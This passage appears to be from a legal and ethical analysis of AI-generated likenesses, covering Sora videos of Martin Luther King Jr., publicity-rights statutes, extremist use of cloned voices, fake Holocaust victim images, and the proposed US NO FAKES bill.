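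The best argument for an opt-out rule is that often nobody exists who could give permission. A teacher who wants a short clip of Abraham Lincoln at Gettysburg would have no one to ask, so a strict opt-in rule would keep most historical figures out of the tool. Heirs can also refuse for poor reasons. Bloomgarden (2013) argues that King's heirs have seemed more interested in profit than in spreading his ideas, and that their control has restricted the use of his image. They charged the foundation that built his memorial in Washington roughly $800,000 for his words and likeness. An opt-in rule would give every estate that kind of power without requiring it to act.

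OpenAI's free speech argument is weaker than its statement suggests. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* notes that the First Amendment applies to government action. OpenAI could refuse to generate King for any reason, just as a publisher can turn down a book about him.

Opting out also burdens the family because, as Rosenberg objects in *Forgiveness Before Permission*, individuals and estates have to search the internet for misuse and then ask for its removal. Bernice King would have to watch the videos and repeat the request to every company with a similar tool. A pause on new videos doesn't remove the old ones, either. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) found a clip of King swearing among the replies to OpenAI's own announcement.

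OpenAI had already reversed a similar default for copyrighted characters. Sora launched with an opt-out for their owners, but within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that rights holders would be able to opt in instead. On paper, this gave characters such as SpongeBob SquarePants more protection than King, probably because film studios have strong copyright claims and large legal departments. Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR that there may be "little legal downside" to waiting for complaints where the law on likenesses is patchy.

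OpenAI could also have banned degrading videos of the dead. It already ran extra filters on videos of real people to catch nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud. Some cases would have been unclear, such as a wrestling match between King and Malcolm X, but the ban would have allowed the Lincoln clip. It would also have protected dead people who had no one to complain for them.

### Who can object for a dead person

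OpenAI offered the opt-out to "authorized representatives or estate owners" but did not define either term. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, adds that it was unclear who counted as a historical figure and whether OpenAI would decide case by case.

King's case was easy because his daughter and his estate, though separate parties, wanted the same thing. King, Inc., the company that made the request, controls his likeness, while Bernice King runs the King Center, a nonprofit that her mother founded. In 2018 the estate's licensing company let the truck brand Ram use one of King's sermons in a Super Bowl advertisement, and the King Center said publicly that neither it nor Bernice King had approved this. If Bernice King and King, Inc. had disagreed about Sora, OpenAI's wording would probably have favoured King, Inc.

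Zelda Williams may not have qualified. Her father left the rights to his name and likeness to a charitable foundation, so the foundation seems to be the "estate owner". Although she knew him and had to see the videos, she would have needed either the foundation's help or a broad reading of "authorized representative".

If a dead celebrity hasn't disposed of the rights by will or contract and the relatives disagree, California law lets the people who together hold more than half of the rights decide, according to the current text of section 3344.1 of the Civil Code on CounselStack. Suppose a singer leaves a widow with half the rights and two sons with a quarter each. Neither the widow alone nor the two sons together can license an AI video, because they would hold only half. But the widow and one son can license it over the other son's objection.

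The AI expert Henry Ajder told the BBC, in a remark PC Gamer reprints, that many dead people lack "well-known and well-resourced estates". Some have no one to act for them at all. A minor jazz singer who died in 1990 without a will, a spouse, children or living parents would be one example. Under an opt-out rule, she would stay unprotected permanently because nobody could send the request. An opt-in rule would protect her completely, but perhaps too strictly, since nobody could approve even a respectful documentary. Section 3344.1 gives her no more protection than OpenAI did, because her rights ended when she died without an heir.

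Ordinary people were in less danger from Sora. At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of photographs of people, so a user couldn't easily supply a picture of a dead neighbour. Other tools have no such restriction.

### The plastic busts of Dr King

An earlier dispute over King did much to shape American law on the use of dead people's likenesses. In 1980 James E. Bolen decided to sell plastic busts of King by mail for $29.95. The King Center refused to take part. Bolen went ahead, advertised the bust in *Ebony* magazine as a way to support the Center, and set aside about 90 cents from each sale for it. He had sold roughly 200 when a federal judge considered the case.

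The Center, King's widow and a record company sued. The judge stopped Bolen from using the Center's name and King's copyrighted speeches but refused to stop sales of the busts, because King had not used his likeness commercially in his lifetime. The federal appeals court then asked Georgia's supreme court what the state's law was.

In *ML KING, JR. CENTER v. Am. Heritage Prod* (1982), the Supreme Court of Georgia held that the right of publicity survives death and that a person can leave it to others. Its reasons were mainly economic. A celebrity's likeness is worth less during life if death could end its value at any moment, and strangers have no good claim to the profits after the celebrity dies.

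The court rejected the federal judge's condition because, if only people who had sold their image could pass on the right, the law would reward selling it. A minister might refuse to trade on his fame because doing so would damage his ministry, and the court thought that such a person deserved protection after death "just as much if not more". It added that King's family wanted to prevent a use they considered "unflattering and unfitting", and that they had a right to protect his memory. This reasoning is closer to the dignity objection than most American decisions on the dead. The vegan campaigner in the sausage example is in much the same position as the minister, except that her children consented.

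The ruling covers only uses "for the financial gain of the appropriator". Justice Weltner agreed that King's side should win but thought this limit would not work. He asked whether a child who won $25 at a school art fair for a bust of King would owe the estate money, and whether a newspaper would owe it for printing a photograph of the child. He argued that almost all speech makes money for someone, so the new right threatened free expression. He would have let courts ask whether Bolen had behaved unconscionably. The majority did not have to address the problem because Bolen had not relied on free speech.

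Weltner's worry proved reasonable. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected a publicity claim against the retail chain Target, which had sold merchandise and works about the civil rights activist Rosa Parks to make a profit. The court relied on the free-speech guarantee in Michigan's constitution, as Harvard Law School's *Eleventh Circuit rejects publicity rights claim for Rosa Parks* explains.

A Sora user who made a video of King robbing a grocery store probably earned nothing from it, so that user would be hard to hold liable under Georgia's right of publicity. OpenAI is a likelier defendant. The ability to make videos of dead famous people presumably attracted customers, and the company offered a better version of the model to ChatGPT Pro subscribers. OpenAI would reply that it supplied a general tool and that its users chose to depict King. Nobody seems to have tested the question in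 court.

### The statutes in California and New York

Georgia's right of publicity comes from court decisions, and the Digital Media Law Project's *Georgia Right of Publicity* confirms that the state has no statute on it. California and New York have statutes that protect the dead. California passed its statute in 1984, after Bela Lugosi's heirs lost their case, and New York's, section 50-f of its Civil Rights Law, has been in force since May 2021.

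California's original rule covered merchandise and advertising. It normally exempted films and online videos, even those with a computer-generated replica of a dead person. AB 1836, enacted on 17 September 2024 according to AGORA's *California AB 1836* (2024), added liability for anyone who "produces, distributes, or makes available" an unauthorised digital replica in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording, even if the replica doesn't advertise anything.

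New York amended its statute on 11 December 2025, two months after the King dispute, according to the law firm MSK. Before that, a filmmaker could use a dead performer's replica without permission by putting a clear disclaimer in the credits. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) removed that defence. The legislature thereby accepted, at least for performers, that a disclaimer doesn't make up for the lack of consent. The act also makes people liable only if they know that they are using a replica and that the right holder has not authorised it.

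| | California, section 3344.1 | New York, section 50-f |
|---|---|---|
| Whose likeness | Anyone whose likeness had commercial value at death or because of it | The same, but only people who lived in New York when they died and died after the law took effect |
| Merchandise and advertising | Covered | Covered |
| Digital replicas in videos and recordings | Covered | Covered for professional actors, singers, dancers and musicians |
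| Term after death | 70 years | 40 years |
| Minimum damages | $750 for merchandise and advertising, $10,000 for replicas | $2,000 |

A proposed federal law would set a national term of protection against replicas, but for now protection depends largely on where a person lived and when they died. Malcolm X lived in New York City, where gunmen killed him in 1965. New York's law doesn't apply to people who died before it took effect, a limit that *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect* describes as probably part of a compromise with the film industry. Even without that limit, the law's replica rule wouldn't cover him, because he was not a performer. His daughter, Ilyasah Shabazz, therefore has no claim under the New York statute.

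Robin Williams is at the other extreme. He was a famous performer who lived in California, and his rights there last until 2084. King falls between them. To decide whether any right survived a celebrity's death, California courts have generally looked to the law of the place where the celebrity lived at the time. The estate of Princess Diana, another of Sora's subjects, lost a California case in 2002 because English law gave her no such right. Georgia law does give King one, but a California judge might then apply Georgia's version, which requires financial gain and has no $10,000 minimum.

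California's new rule also has two weaknesses. An older sentence near the end of section 3344.1 still limits liability under the section to products, services and advertising. Read literally, it would cancel most of AB 1836. A court would probably try to avoid that reading, but defendants have good reason to argue for it. Estates must also register their claim with the state before they can recover damages for a use, so an estate that registers only after a video goes viral may get nothing for its earlier spread.

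CCIA's *Joint Letter for CA AB 1836 Oppose* (2024), from a computer industry association and its allies, asked the legislature to limit liability further, to those who knew that the right holder had not consented. The enacted text has no such condition, so on its face a company that makes a replica available could owe $10,000 without knowing anything about the video. The company could still argue that section 230 protects it from liability for its users' material, but this argument is weaker for a platform whose own model generated the video than for one that only hosted it.

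### Why a user's clip may be lawful

Suppose a student uses a tool like Sora to make a ten-second clip of a dead comedian falling down a manhole, and posts it for friends. The student isn't selling or advertising anything, so the merchandise rules in both states don't apply. Before 2025, that would have been enough to clear the student in California. Now the clip probably counts as an audiovisual work containing a digital replica, so the student needs an exemption.

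California exempts replicas used for comment, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody, and New York has a similar list. The manhole clip may not comment on anything, but the statutes don't define satire, and a judge would be reluctant to deny a joke the exemption because it was stupid. California also exempts portrayals of people as themselves in a documentary or in a "historical or biographical manner", even if partly fictionalised, unless the maker intends to pass the work off as an authentic recording and succeeds. A watermarked clip of King in a supermarket might or might not be historical or biographical, but it would easily pass the part of the test about deception because few people would believe it, and a more absurd insult would be even less likely to be mistaken for real footage.

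California's and New York's statutes on dead people's likenesses also exempt uses in connection with a political campaign. On a plain reading, neither would require the estate's permission for a candidate to broadcast a replica of King asking people to vote for them. Laws on election deepfakes might apply, but many of them protect candidates and voters rather than third parties such as King.

The First Amendment can defeat a claim even when no exemption applies. California's test comes from the state Supreme Court's decision in *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001). Saderup made a charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a slapstick trio whose members had all died, and sold it on prints and T-shirts. The company that owned the Stooges' rights sued and won his $75,000 in profits, plus $150,000 in legal fees.

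The court accepted that Saderup's portraits were expressive works and that selling them did not remove their constitutional protection. It then asked whether he had transformed the likeness, a test later applied to the maker of Reface over its face-swapping app. Under this test, the estate wins if the likeness is the "very sum and substance" of the work and not just its raw material. In doubtful cases, a court can also ask whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. Saderup lost because his drawings, though skilful, were conventional portraits whose value came from the Stooges' fame.

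The same court reached the opposite result in *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003). A comic book had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into villains who were half human and half worm. The brothers found this insulting, but the court held that the artists had transformed their likenesses.

Under this test, Robin Williams's estate would have a good case against a realistic AI video of him performing a new stand-up routine in his own style, because his likeness is hardly transformed. If a user turned him into a worm, the estate would probably lose. The court reasoned that a faithful imitation can compete with the celebrity's own work, while fans will not buy a grotesque distortion as a substitute. That reasoning makes sense for protecting a market but very little sense for protecting a person from insult.

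The video of King shoplifting in a grocery store is harder to classify, because it copies his face and voice literally but places him in a scene the user invented. In a 2011 case about a video game, a California appeals court held that realistic avatars of the band No Doubt were not transformed, even though players could make them sing songs the band would never have chosen. The avatars were still doing what made the band famous, which was playing rock music. The grocery store video doesn't show King doing what made him famous, so his estate could not simply rely on that reasoning. The estate would have a stronger case against the altered "I Have a Dream" speech, which does, though the user would argue that the monkey noises were the added expression.

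### Disrespect and property

Bernice King wrote that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness." This description seems fair, but it fails as a legal argument because the First Amendment protects foolishness. The court in *Comedy III* stated explicitly that vulgar expression receives as much protection as any other. It also called the right of publicity "essentially an economic right". The holder of that right can stop others from taking the value of a celebrity's fame, but has no "right of censorship" over portrayals the holder dislikes.

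Zelda Williams objected to the "puppeteering" of her father, and the joint statement by OpenAI and King's estate called the videos "disrespectful". None of the families complained that Sora users had taken business from them. The California and New York statutes require permission from whoever owns the right, whether or not the video is respectful, and they describe the right as property that its owners can freely transfer. If King's estate sold its rights to an investment company, and the company licensed the grocery store video for a fee, his daughter could not use either statute to stop it. Even a reverent replica of a dead singer in a music video could cost its maker $10,000 in California if it was unlicensed.

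Lawmakers could not close this gap just by banning disrespectful replicas. In 2017 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that refused registration to trademarks that "disparage" people, living or dead, because the government may not penalise speech for the viewpoint it expresses. A law that allowed flattering videos of King but prohibited insulting ones would face the same objection. Requiring permission for all replicas avoids this problem, but it subjects tributes to the same restriction as insults.

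Bernice King would have a more direct claim under article 994 of China's Civil Code, which lets a child sue over harm to a dead parent's likeness, reputation or honour. German courts would ask whether the videos degraded her father. Both approaches give judges more power over satire than American courts would allow. But the constitutional limits on lawmakers did not apply to OpenAI, a private company, so it could have refused to make degrading videos of any dead person from Sora's first day, whether or not there was an estate to ask.

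## Cloned voices and faces in extremist propaganda

Most of the Sora users who put Martin Luther King Jr. in demeaning videos seem to have wanted a laugh, but extremists use AI replicas to spread hatred. They do not always wrong the person they portray. They have made living celebrities appear to read racist texts aloud, and they have made Adolf Hitler address people who speak no German. Other people, often with no ideology, have altered or invented the faces of Holocaust victims.

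### Celebrities made to voice hatred

In January 2023, ElevenLabs released a test version of its voice-cloning service. Within days, users of the anonymous message board 4chan shared fake recordings of famous people. Vice found clips, some of them racist, that sounded like the podcaster Joe Rogan, the commentator Ben Shapiro and the actor Emma Watson. In one, Watson appeared to read from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023) also describes a fake Hillary Clinton reading a transphobic text. ElevenLabs acknowledged the misuse and later introduced consent checks and account monitoring. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that these measures have not been enough to stop extremists.

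Few 4chan users can have believed that Watson admired Hitler, since they knew the recording was fake, and she seems unlikely to have lost any work over it. The clip is therefore close to a pure example of the dignity objection. Watson could narrate the same passage for a documentary without endorsing it, but she would have agreed to do so and known how the documentary would present it. The makers of the clip took that decision away from her, which is the wrong Kirkpatrick describes, and they probably chose her because she would so obviously have refused. They also insulted Jews, who would have had the same complaint if the clip had used an unknown voice.

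When a fake video portrays an official, the people it attacks may have more to complain about than the official does. In December 2025 two gunmen killed fifteen people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. One fake video then showed the head of the Australian Federal Police announcing the arrest of four Indian nationals, and another showed the premier of New South Wales cancelling Pakistanis' visas. The police could correct the first video with a statement, but Indians in Australia had no comparable way to answer it. Lala (2026) argues in *From Confusion to Extremism* that the confusion such videos cause may push people towards extremist explanations, but she does not test this.

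### Hitler's speeches in English

In the best-known study of AI clones of perpetrators, *Content glorifying Hitler surges online amid growing historical revisionism* (2024), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found hundreds of videos on X, TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in which AI had translated Hitler's speeches into English.

The study's main figure, more than 50 million views during 2024, covers all the material ISD found that glorified Hitler or questioned the facts about him, with or without AI. People often misquote it as the audience for the AI speeches alone, as both Lala and GNET do. ISD's separate figures for AI speeches include 7.9 million views for one post on X, 6.9 million for seven YouTube videos and 4.9 million for one Instagram clip, which add up to just under 20 million.

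View counts are weak evidence of persuasion because they don't show whether viewers watched to the end, agreed or were appalled. The Forward notes that some TikTok users set the Hitler audio to videos that mocked him. Comments are slightly better evidence. More than half of the roughly 16,000 comments under one 1922 speech, which had 1.2 million views, seemed to praise it. But there was only about one comment for every 75 views, admirers are probably more likely to comment, and many who praised the speech may already have admired Hitler. Measuring persuasion would require comparing people who watched the speeches with similar people who did not, which ISD did not attempt. The video of the 1922 speech carried an educational disclaimer, so the praise does suggest that labels have limits.

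ISD also did not draw a representative sample, so its figures cannot show how common the speeches are. *AI or Aryan Ideals?* (Dean, 2025) was more systematic. Dean collected 38 public white supremacist channels on the messaging app Telegram by snowball sampling, which uses known channels to find more. From posts between January 2018 and April 2024, he selected 850 that discussed AI or contained AI-made material, and coded 1,077 instances of engagement with AI.

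In 447 of those instances, white supremacists were using AI rather than just discussing it. Half of these were propaganda images, most often hateful memes. Audio and video accounted for 44, or 10%, most commonly restored or translated Hitler speeches. Another 34 were disinformation, mainly faked pictures, including one of Watson as a Nazi. So cloned voices were a small part of what these channels produced, at least until spring 2024. Dean only included channels that already had AI posts, so he can't say how many white supremacists use AI. He also doesn't report checking whether a second person would code the posts the same way.

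Supporters of the Islamic State have used AI to "resurrect dead ideologues" in videos, according to *Coordinating Through Chaos* (Ayad, 2026), which examined 500 accounts, channels and websites linked to the group over a month from December 2025. It does not count these videos. Ayad told 404 Media about one in which the group's late leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi gives speeches again (*The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders*, 2026). Some videos place him in a meadow full of flowers. Genuine recordings still attract an audience too. The most popular of 90 videos on one Instagram account used old audio of dead ideologues and had 77,600 views.

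### On whose behalf to object

It would be strange to object to the English speeches on Hitler's behalf. De Ruiter would ask whether Hitler would have minded, and he would probably have been delighted to reach millions of new listeners. The clips also attribute no new opinion to him, just as the synthetic recording of John F. Kennedy's last speech attributed none to Kennedy. Under Kirkpatrick's theory, the clips might still wrong Hitler because nobody with authority approved the performance, but that seems to deserve little weight.

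The people with a serious complaint about propaganda that uses Hitler's likeness are those he murdered and those his admirers still threaten. Pitcher argues that events after a person's death can harm the person who was once alive. A woman murdered at Auschwitz had about as strong an interest as anyone can have in the world never honouring her murderer for killing her. Survivors and victims' relatives have to watch people honour him.

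The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron explains the complaint of people alive today in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He uses "dignity" to mean a person's standing as an equal member of society, and the assurance that others will treat them as one when they go to work or walk down the street. He argues that hate speech undermines that assurance and shows other bigots that they are not alone. The comments under the 1922 speech may well have had the second effect even if they converted nobody. Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of argument. He thought a majority that silences bigots loses some of its right to impose anti-discrimination laws on them, because they had no fair chance to argue against those laws.

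A printed translation of the same speech would raise much less concern. In the old newsreels, Hitler shouts in a language most English speakers don't understand. The clone lets him speak to them directly, so the danger comes from making him appealing rather than from deceiving anyone about what he said. The same clip can be harmless in a history lecture. The objection to the advertisement in which the vegan campaigner's replica endorsed sausages applied wherever it appeared, whereas the objection to a cloned Hitler is about people using him to celebrate what he did.

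### Altered and invented victims

The Auschwitz Memorial posts short biographies of victims with photographs from its archive. In May 2025 it warned that a Facebook page called 90's History was copying the biographies and replacing the photographs with AI pictures. Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* describes two of these pictures. The page replaced a grainy photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman whom the Nazis deported in 1942, with a polished portrait. For Léon Gorfinkel, a French child murdered at Auschwitz, it invented a birthday scene with a cake. The memorial called the pictures "a profound act of disrespect", but Meta told the memorial that they broke no rules.

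Some of the victims never existed. CP24's *‘Incredibly offensive’: Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, describes a post about a girl named Yvette Kahn, who appears in no database of the dead. Another post showed Hannelore Kaufmann of Berlin on a tricycle and said she died at Auschwitz, but the real girl of that name lived in western Germany and died at Sobibor.

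Many of the people behind these posts seem to be motivated by money rather than ideology. Researchers told AFP that the posters are often based in South Asia and are paid by Facebook when Westerners react to a post. Others use such material deliberately to blur who was a victim and who was a perpetrator, according to *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site, January 2026), an open letter from German memorials and archives.

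The page replaced Waterman-de Jong's archive photograph, one of the few things left of her, with a portrait of a more attractive stranger. The portrait does not obviously insult her or show her endorsing anything, but her complaint would be that it removes her from her own story. Gorfinkel's birthday scene keeps his name and his murder because those draw a reaction, and invents the rest of his life, which is a fairly clear case of using a person merely as a means.

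Chajka Brander, who was 100 when AFP's report appeared, lost all her relatives in the Holocaust. Camp guards took her photographs, and she no longer remembers her father's face. Her granddaughter said of the fakes that "it almost seems like it's mocking", as if someone could artificially recreate the loss.

Because Yvette Kahn never existed, the people with a complaint about her picture are the real victims. Anyone who finds out that she was invented may start to doubt them too. Some people who share such pictures don't think this matters. EBU Spotlight's *Auschwitz Memorial steps in over viral AI photo of violinist* quotes a Facebook user who thought it "irrelevant" whether the man in one picture was real, because the picture countered attempts to trivialise the Holocaust. Novelists have invented victims for the same reason, sometimes very well, but their readers know they are reading fiction,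 while a post with a name, a date and an old-looking photograph is presented as a record. A prominent label would answer most of the objection to Kahn's picture, but it would help Waterman-de Jong less, because the real photograph would still be missing.

Other fakes attack victims openly. *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), by CyberWell, a group that campaigns against antisemitism online, examined 307 antisemitic AI posts from January 2025 to February 2026. About a fifth concerned the Holocaust, and more of these mocked the dead than denied the murders. Lala reports that after the Bondi attack, a fake picture showed a victim having red make-up applied, to suggest that the attack was staged.

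AI can also preserve a survivor's memories without these problems. Steven Mendelsson, who reached Britain as a child refugee, gave interviews to Britain's National Holocaust Centre and Museum before he died, and visitors can now ask an AI version of him questions. He took part in the project himself, and the memories it presents are his own.

### Why private claims rarely work

Watson is alive, so she has the best chance of a private claim, but most of the available claims don't suit her case well. The right of publicity usually requires a commercial use, and the 4chan clip didn't advertise anything. Defamation and false light both depend on a false impression, so they are plausible only if the clip reaches people who think it is real. Data protection law suits her better because it doesn't require deception or commercial use, but she would still have to identify the anonymous user who posted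 the clip.

The Bondi victim could argue defamation more easily, if he is alive, because the picture accuses him of fraud.

Defamation and false light claims normally fail when the person depicted is dead, because both require a living claimant. A longer post-mortem right would not help against the Hitler speeches either, since it would belong to his heirs. A property right can occasionally help victims, but that depends on who happens to own it. The state of Bavaria held the copyright in *Mein Kampf* and used it to block reprints until it expired at the end of 2015.

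A likeness claim for Waterman-de Jong would, oddly, be weaker because the AI portrait is inaccurate. It doesn't look like her, so it arguably isn't her likeness, and the page has used only her name and history. Germany also protects a person's portrait for only ten years after death, and that period ended long ago for everyone who died in the camps.

German courts have gone further than most in recognising claims by living people. In 1979 the BGH ruled on posters that called the murder of six million Jews a swindle. The plaintiff was born after the war, and his Jewish grandfather had died at Auschwitz. The court held that recognition of this persecution is part of the personal dignity of Jews living in Germany, so he could demand that the denial stop. That ruling could cover a cloned speech captioned with the same lie, but probably not a sentimental picture of a child with a cake, because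 the picture contains no denial of the murders.

### What German criminal law protects

Germany's criminal code fits these complaints better, and a prosecutor can act without waiting for someone to sue. Section 130 punishes incitement to hatred against national, racial, religious or ethnic groups, as well as denying or playing down the Nazi genocide, where this could disturb the public peace. A paragraph added in 2005 also punishes anyone who publicly approves of, glorifies or justifies Nazi rule in a way that violates "the dignity of the victims" and disturbs the peace.

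The paragraph on glorification matches the complaint about the Hitler speeches almost exactly. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld that paragraph in 2009, in a case about rallies in memory of Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess. The court agreed with the organiser that the law singled out one opinion, which would ordinarily have made it unconstitutional. But it allowed an exception because the Federal Republic had defined itself against Nazi rule. The court also accepted that glorifying the regime will usually violate the dignity of those it persecuted.

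Section 86a of the German Criminal Code bans the symbols of Nazi and other prohibited organisations, including slogans and salutes, and German courts have treated Hitler's portrait as one of these symbols. The ban has exceptions for teaching, research, art and reporting, which would protect a clip shown in a history lecture. The ban is less useful against a speech played over footage of a landscape, because a prosecutor would have to rely on what the voice says.

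Section 189 makes it a crime to disparage the memory of a dead person. Normally a close relative has to request a prosecution, which would leave many Holocaust victims unprotected because the Nazis killed their families too. The code therefore allows prosecution without a request when the disparagement is public and connected with the person's death as a victim of Nazi or other tyrannical rule, unless a relative objects. Of the laws considered so far, this one deals most directly with dead people who have nobody to speak for them. It would cover a video that mocks a named victim, but courts require a serious insult, and the cake and the tricycle are probably not insulting enough.

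The memorials therefore asked the platforms in a letter to label all AI-generated content, proactively remove material that distorts history, and exclude offending accounts from payment schemes. Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, supported labels and, where necessary, removal as "a matter of respect" for those killed and persecuted, according to Israel National News. Stopping the payments seems the most promising of these ideas, because it removes the reason for making most of the sentimental fakes and doesn't require a judge to decide whether a fake is insulting.

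### One hour to remove a video

The EU's regulation on terrorist content online, which has applied since June 2022, works much faster than a prosecution. An authority in any member state can order a hosting service to remove terrorist material, and the service must block the material throughout the EU within one hour of receiving the order. A company that systematically fails to comply risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

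Under the regulation, terrorist content includes material that recruits for a terrorist group. It also includes material that glorifies terrorist acts, if it encourages people to commit more of them and creates a danger that they will. A video of a cloned al-Baghdadi urging attacks would easily qualify, but a silent tribute set among flowers might not. A Hitler speech fits the definition poorly because praise for a dead dictator's government does not necessarily encourage a terrorist offence today. The regulation exempts educational, journalistic, artistic and research uses, and does not cover private messages.

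The hour also starts only when the order arrives, so somebody has to find the video first. Ayad describes a genuine Islamic State video, posted by a Bengali-language account, that gained 71,000 views in 18 hours. According to CyberWell, platforms eventually removed 87% of the posts that glorified, justified or called for violence against Jews, but many had already spread widely.

### California's election laws in court

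American governments can do far less, because the First Amendment protects hateful speech with only narrow exceptions. One exception covers speech intended and likely to cause imminent lawless action, but an old speech with background music will rarely meet that test. California instead tried to regulate election deepfakes with two laws passed in September 2024, but a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down both in August 2025.

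The first law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) explains. Mendez held that section 230 overrode the law because the platforms had not made the videos. He did not rule on free speech. According to a court filing published by ADF (2025), a conservative legal group on the winning side, he had no need to because California agreed not to enforce the law against online services.

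The other law, AB 2839, applied to the people who posted the videos. It prohibited realistic fakes that showed candidates doing or saying things they had not, if the fakes were likely to damage the candidates' reputations or electoral prospects. It allowed satire only with a disclaimer, and anyone who received a prohibited video could sue. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, sets out the arguments. Christopher Kohls had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an AI copy of her voice.

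California argued that the law restricted only videos presented as authentic records, and compared it to the law on fraud and defamation. It cited robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell people not to vote. Its expert said that deepfakes are hard to forget and spread too quickly for governments to correct. The state also said that Kohls had nothing to fear because his videos were parody, but it had weakened that argument earlier in the case by saying that a voter could have mistaken the Harris video for a real one.

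Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but held that the law restricted far more speech than necessary. Unlike defamation law, it covered likely harm without requiring an actual injury, and it let almost anybody sue, not only the injured person. It also penalised fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. California could have confined it to lies about when and where to vote, or to lawsuits by candidates who had suffered harm. The judge thought fact-checking and users' corrections might work as well. The disclaimer "would kill the joke" and would fill the whole screen in many videos.

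His point about one-sidedness is hard to answer, and it matters for the dignity objection. Under AB 2839, a fake in which Harris endorsed a popular cause she opposed might have been lawful, although it would have put words in her mouth just as much as Kohls's parody did. His confidence in existing remedies is less convincing, because an election will usually be over before a defamation case reaches trial. The law existed to protect voters, and a narrower one that let only the person portrayed sue would avoid one of his main objections.

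Even that would not help the people a cloned Hitler attacks, because the clone is not a likeness of them. TikTok removed all the Hitler videos that ISD had identified on its platform, but it did so under its own rules. An American court would be very unlikely to order X to remove such videos.

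## The US NO FAKES bill and Denmark's likeness law

Emma Watson had few good claims over the clip in which her cloned voice read from *Mein Kampf*. The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591), a bill before the US Senate, would give her a much better one. It would let people control realistic computer-generated copies of their face or voice, even if they aren't famous and the copy doesn't advertise anything. Denmark's government has drafted a similar rule as an amendment to its Copyright Act.

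Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, introduced the NO FAKES bill on 20 May 2026 with 15 co-sponsors from both parties. Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the Judiciary Committee amended it and approved it unanimously by voice vote on 18 June. The full Senate has not voted on it. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025, but it covers only intimate images, which platforms must remove within 48 hours of a victim's report, according to Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*.

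### What counts as a digital replica

The bill covers a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. It applies to works in which the person never performed or appeared, such as the Watson clip, and to real footage if someone has materially altered the "fundamental character" of the performance. The propagandists who gave Andrei Jikh new words about Canada clearly made such an alteration. Molly Tranchin's case is less clear, because a court would have to decide whether making a bralette look transparent changes the fundamental character of an underwear advertisement.

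A cartoon falls outside the definition because it isn't realistic. An impressionist in heavy make-up also falls outside it because the performance isn't computer-generated. Bette Midler would therefore still have to rely on state law if a singer were hired to imitate her.

The bill doesn't specify who has to be able to identify the person. This matters for Olga Loiek, because her double's customers thought they were looking at a Russian called Natasha. The sensible reading is that people who know Loiek must be able to recognise her, since otherwise the bill would protect only the famous. A clause that the committee added supports this reading, because it would be unnecessary if the bill protected only them. It excuses a purely coincidental resemblance to somebody who has no public recognition, or whose likeness has no commercial value. So a company that invents a woman to praise its face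 cream wouldn't owe money to a dental nurse who happens to look like her.

People who post a replica are liable only if they know that nobody authorised it, or deliberately avoid finding out. Toolmakers are liable if their product is mainly designed or marketed to copy specific people without permission, or has little other commercial use. The maker of a general video model such as Sora would probably not be liable under either the bill or Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

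### Licences and heirs

Under the bill, the new right is a property right, but people can't sell it during their lives. The committee added that creditors can't take it either, even in bankruptcy. This meets part of Rothman's objection to transferable publicity rights. But people can still license their likeness, and an exclusive licence could give someone else most of the control over it for years.

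Under the NO FAKES bill, a living adult's licence could last no more than ten years and would have to be in writing, with "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses". California has a similar rule for performers, but a vague clause can still be valid if the performer had a lawyer. Under the federal bill, it could be valid only if a union agreement on digital replicas governed the licence. A child's licence could last five years at most, would need a court's approval and would end when the child turned 18.

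Dan Dewhirst's licence for an avatar that would read almost any script would probably fail this test. But the licensing rules would apply only to contracts signed after the bill became law, so they would not cover his. The ten-year limit applies to the licence, but videos made under it can stay in use after it expires if its terms allow, so a commercial made in the ninth year could still be running in the thirtieth.

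When a person dies, the right passes to the heirs for ten years. They can renew it for five years at a time, until 70 years after the death, if they register with the Copyright Office and show authorised public use of the likeness in the two years before each renewal.

This gives heirs a reason to exploit a likeness and penalises those who keep it private. Georgia's supreme court thought that a minister who refused to make money from his fame deserved at least as much protection as someone who did. Under the bill, heirs who continued his refusal could lose the right after ten years. The committee softened this by counting the sale of old recordings and films as public use. Robin Williams's films are still on sale, so his foundation could probably keep the right while obeying the ban in his will on commercial use of his image. The family of a schoolteacher who never made a film could not keep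 the right this way.

Heirs of people who died ten or more years before enactment could register up to 90 days after the law took effect if they could show recent authorised use. That could help Malcolm X's daughter Ilyasah Shabazz, who has no claim under New York's statute. His heirs' right could last until February 2035, 70 years after his death.

The vegan campaigner's children could still license the sausage advertisement, because the bill requires the heirs' signature but doesn't require them to follow what she would have wanted. However, she could leave the right to someone else in her will, such as a vegan charity.

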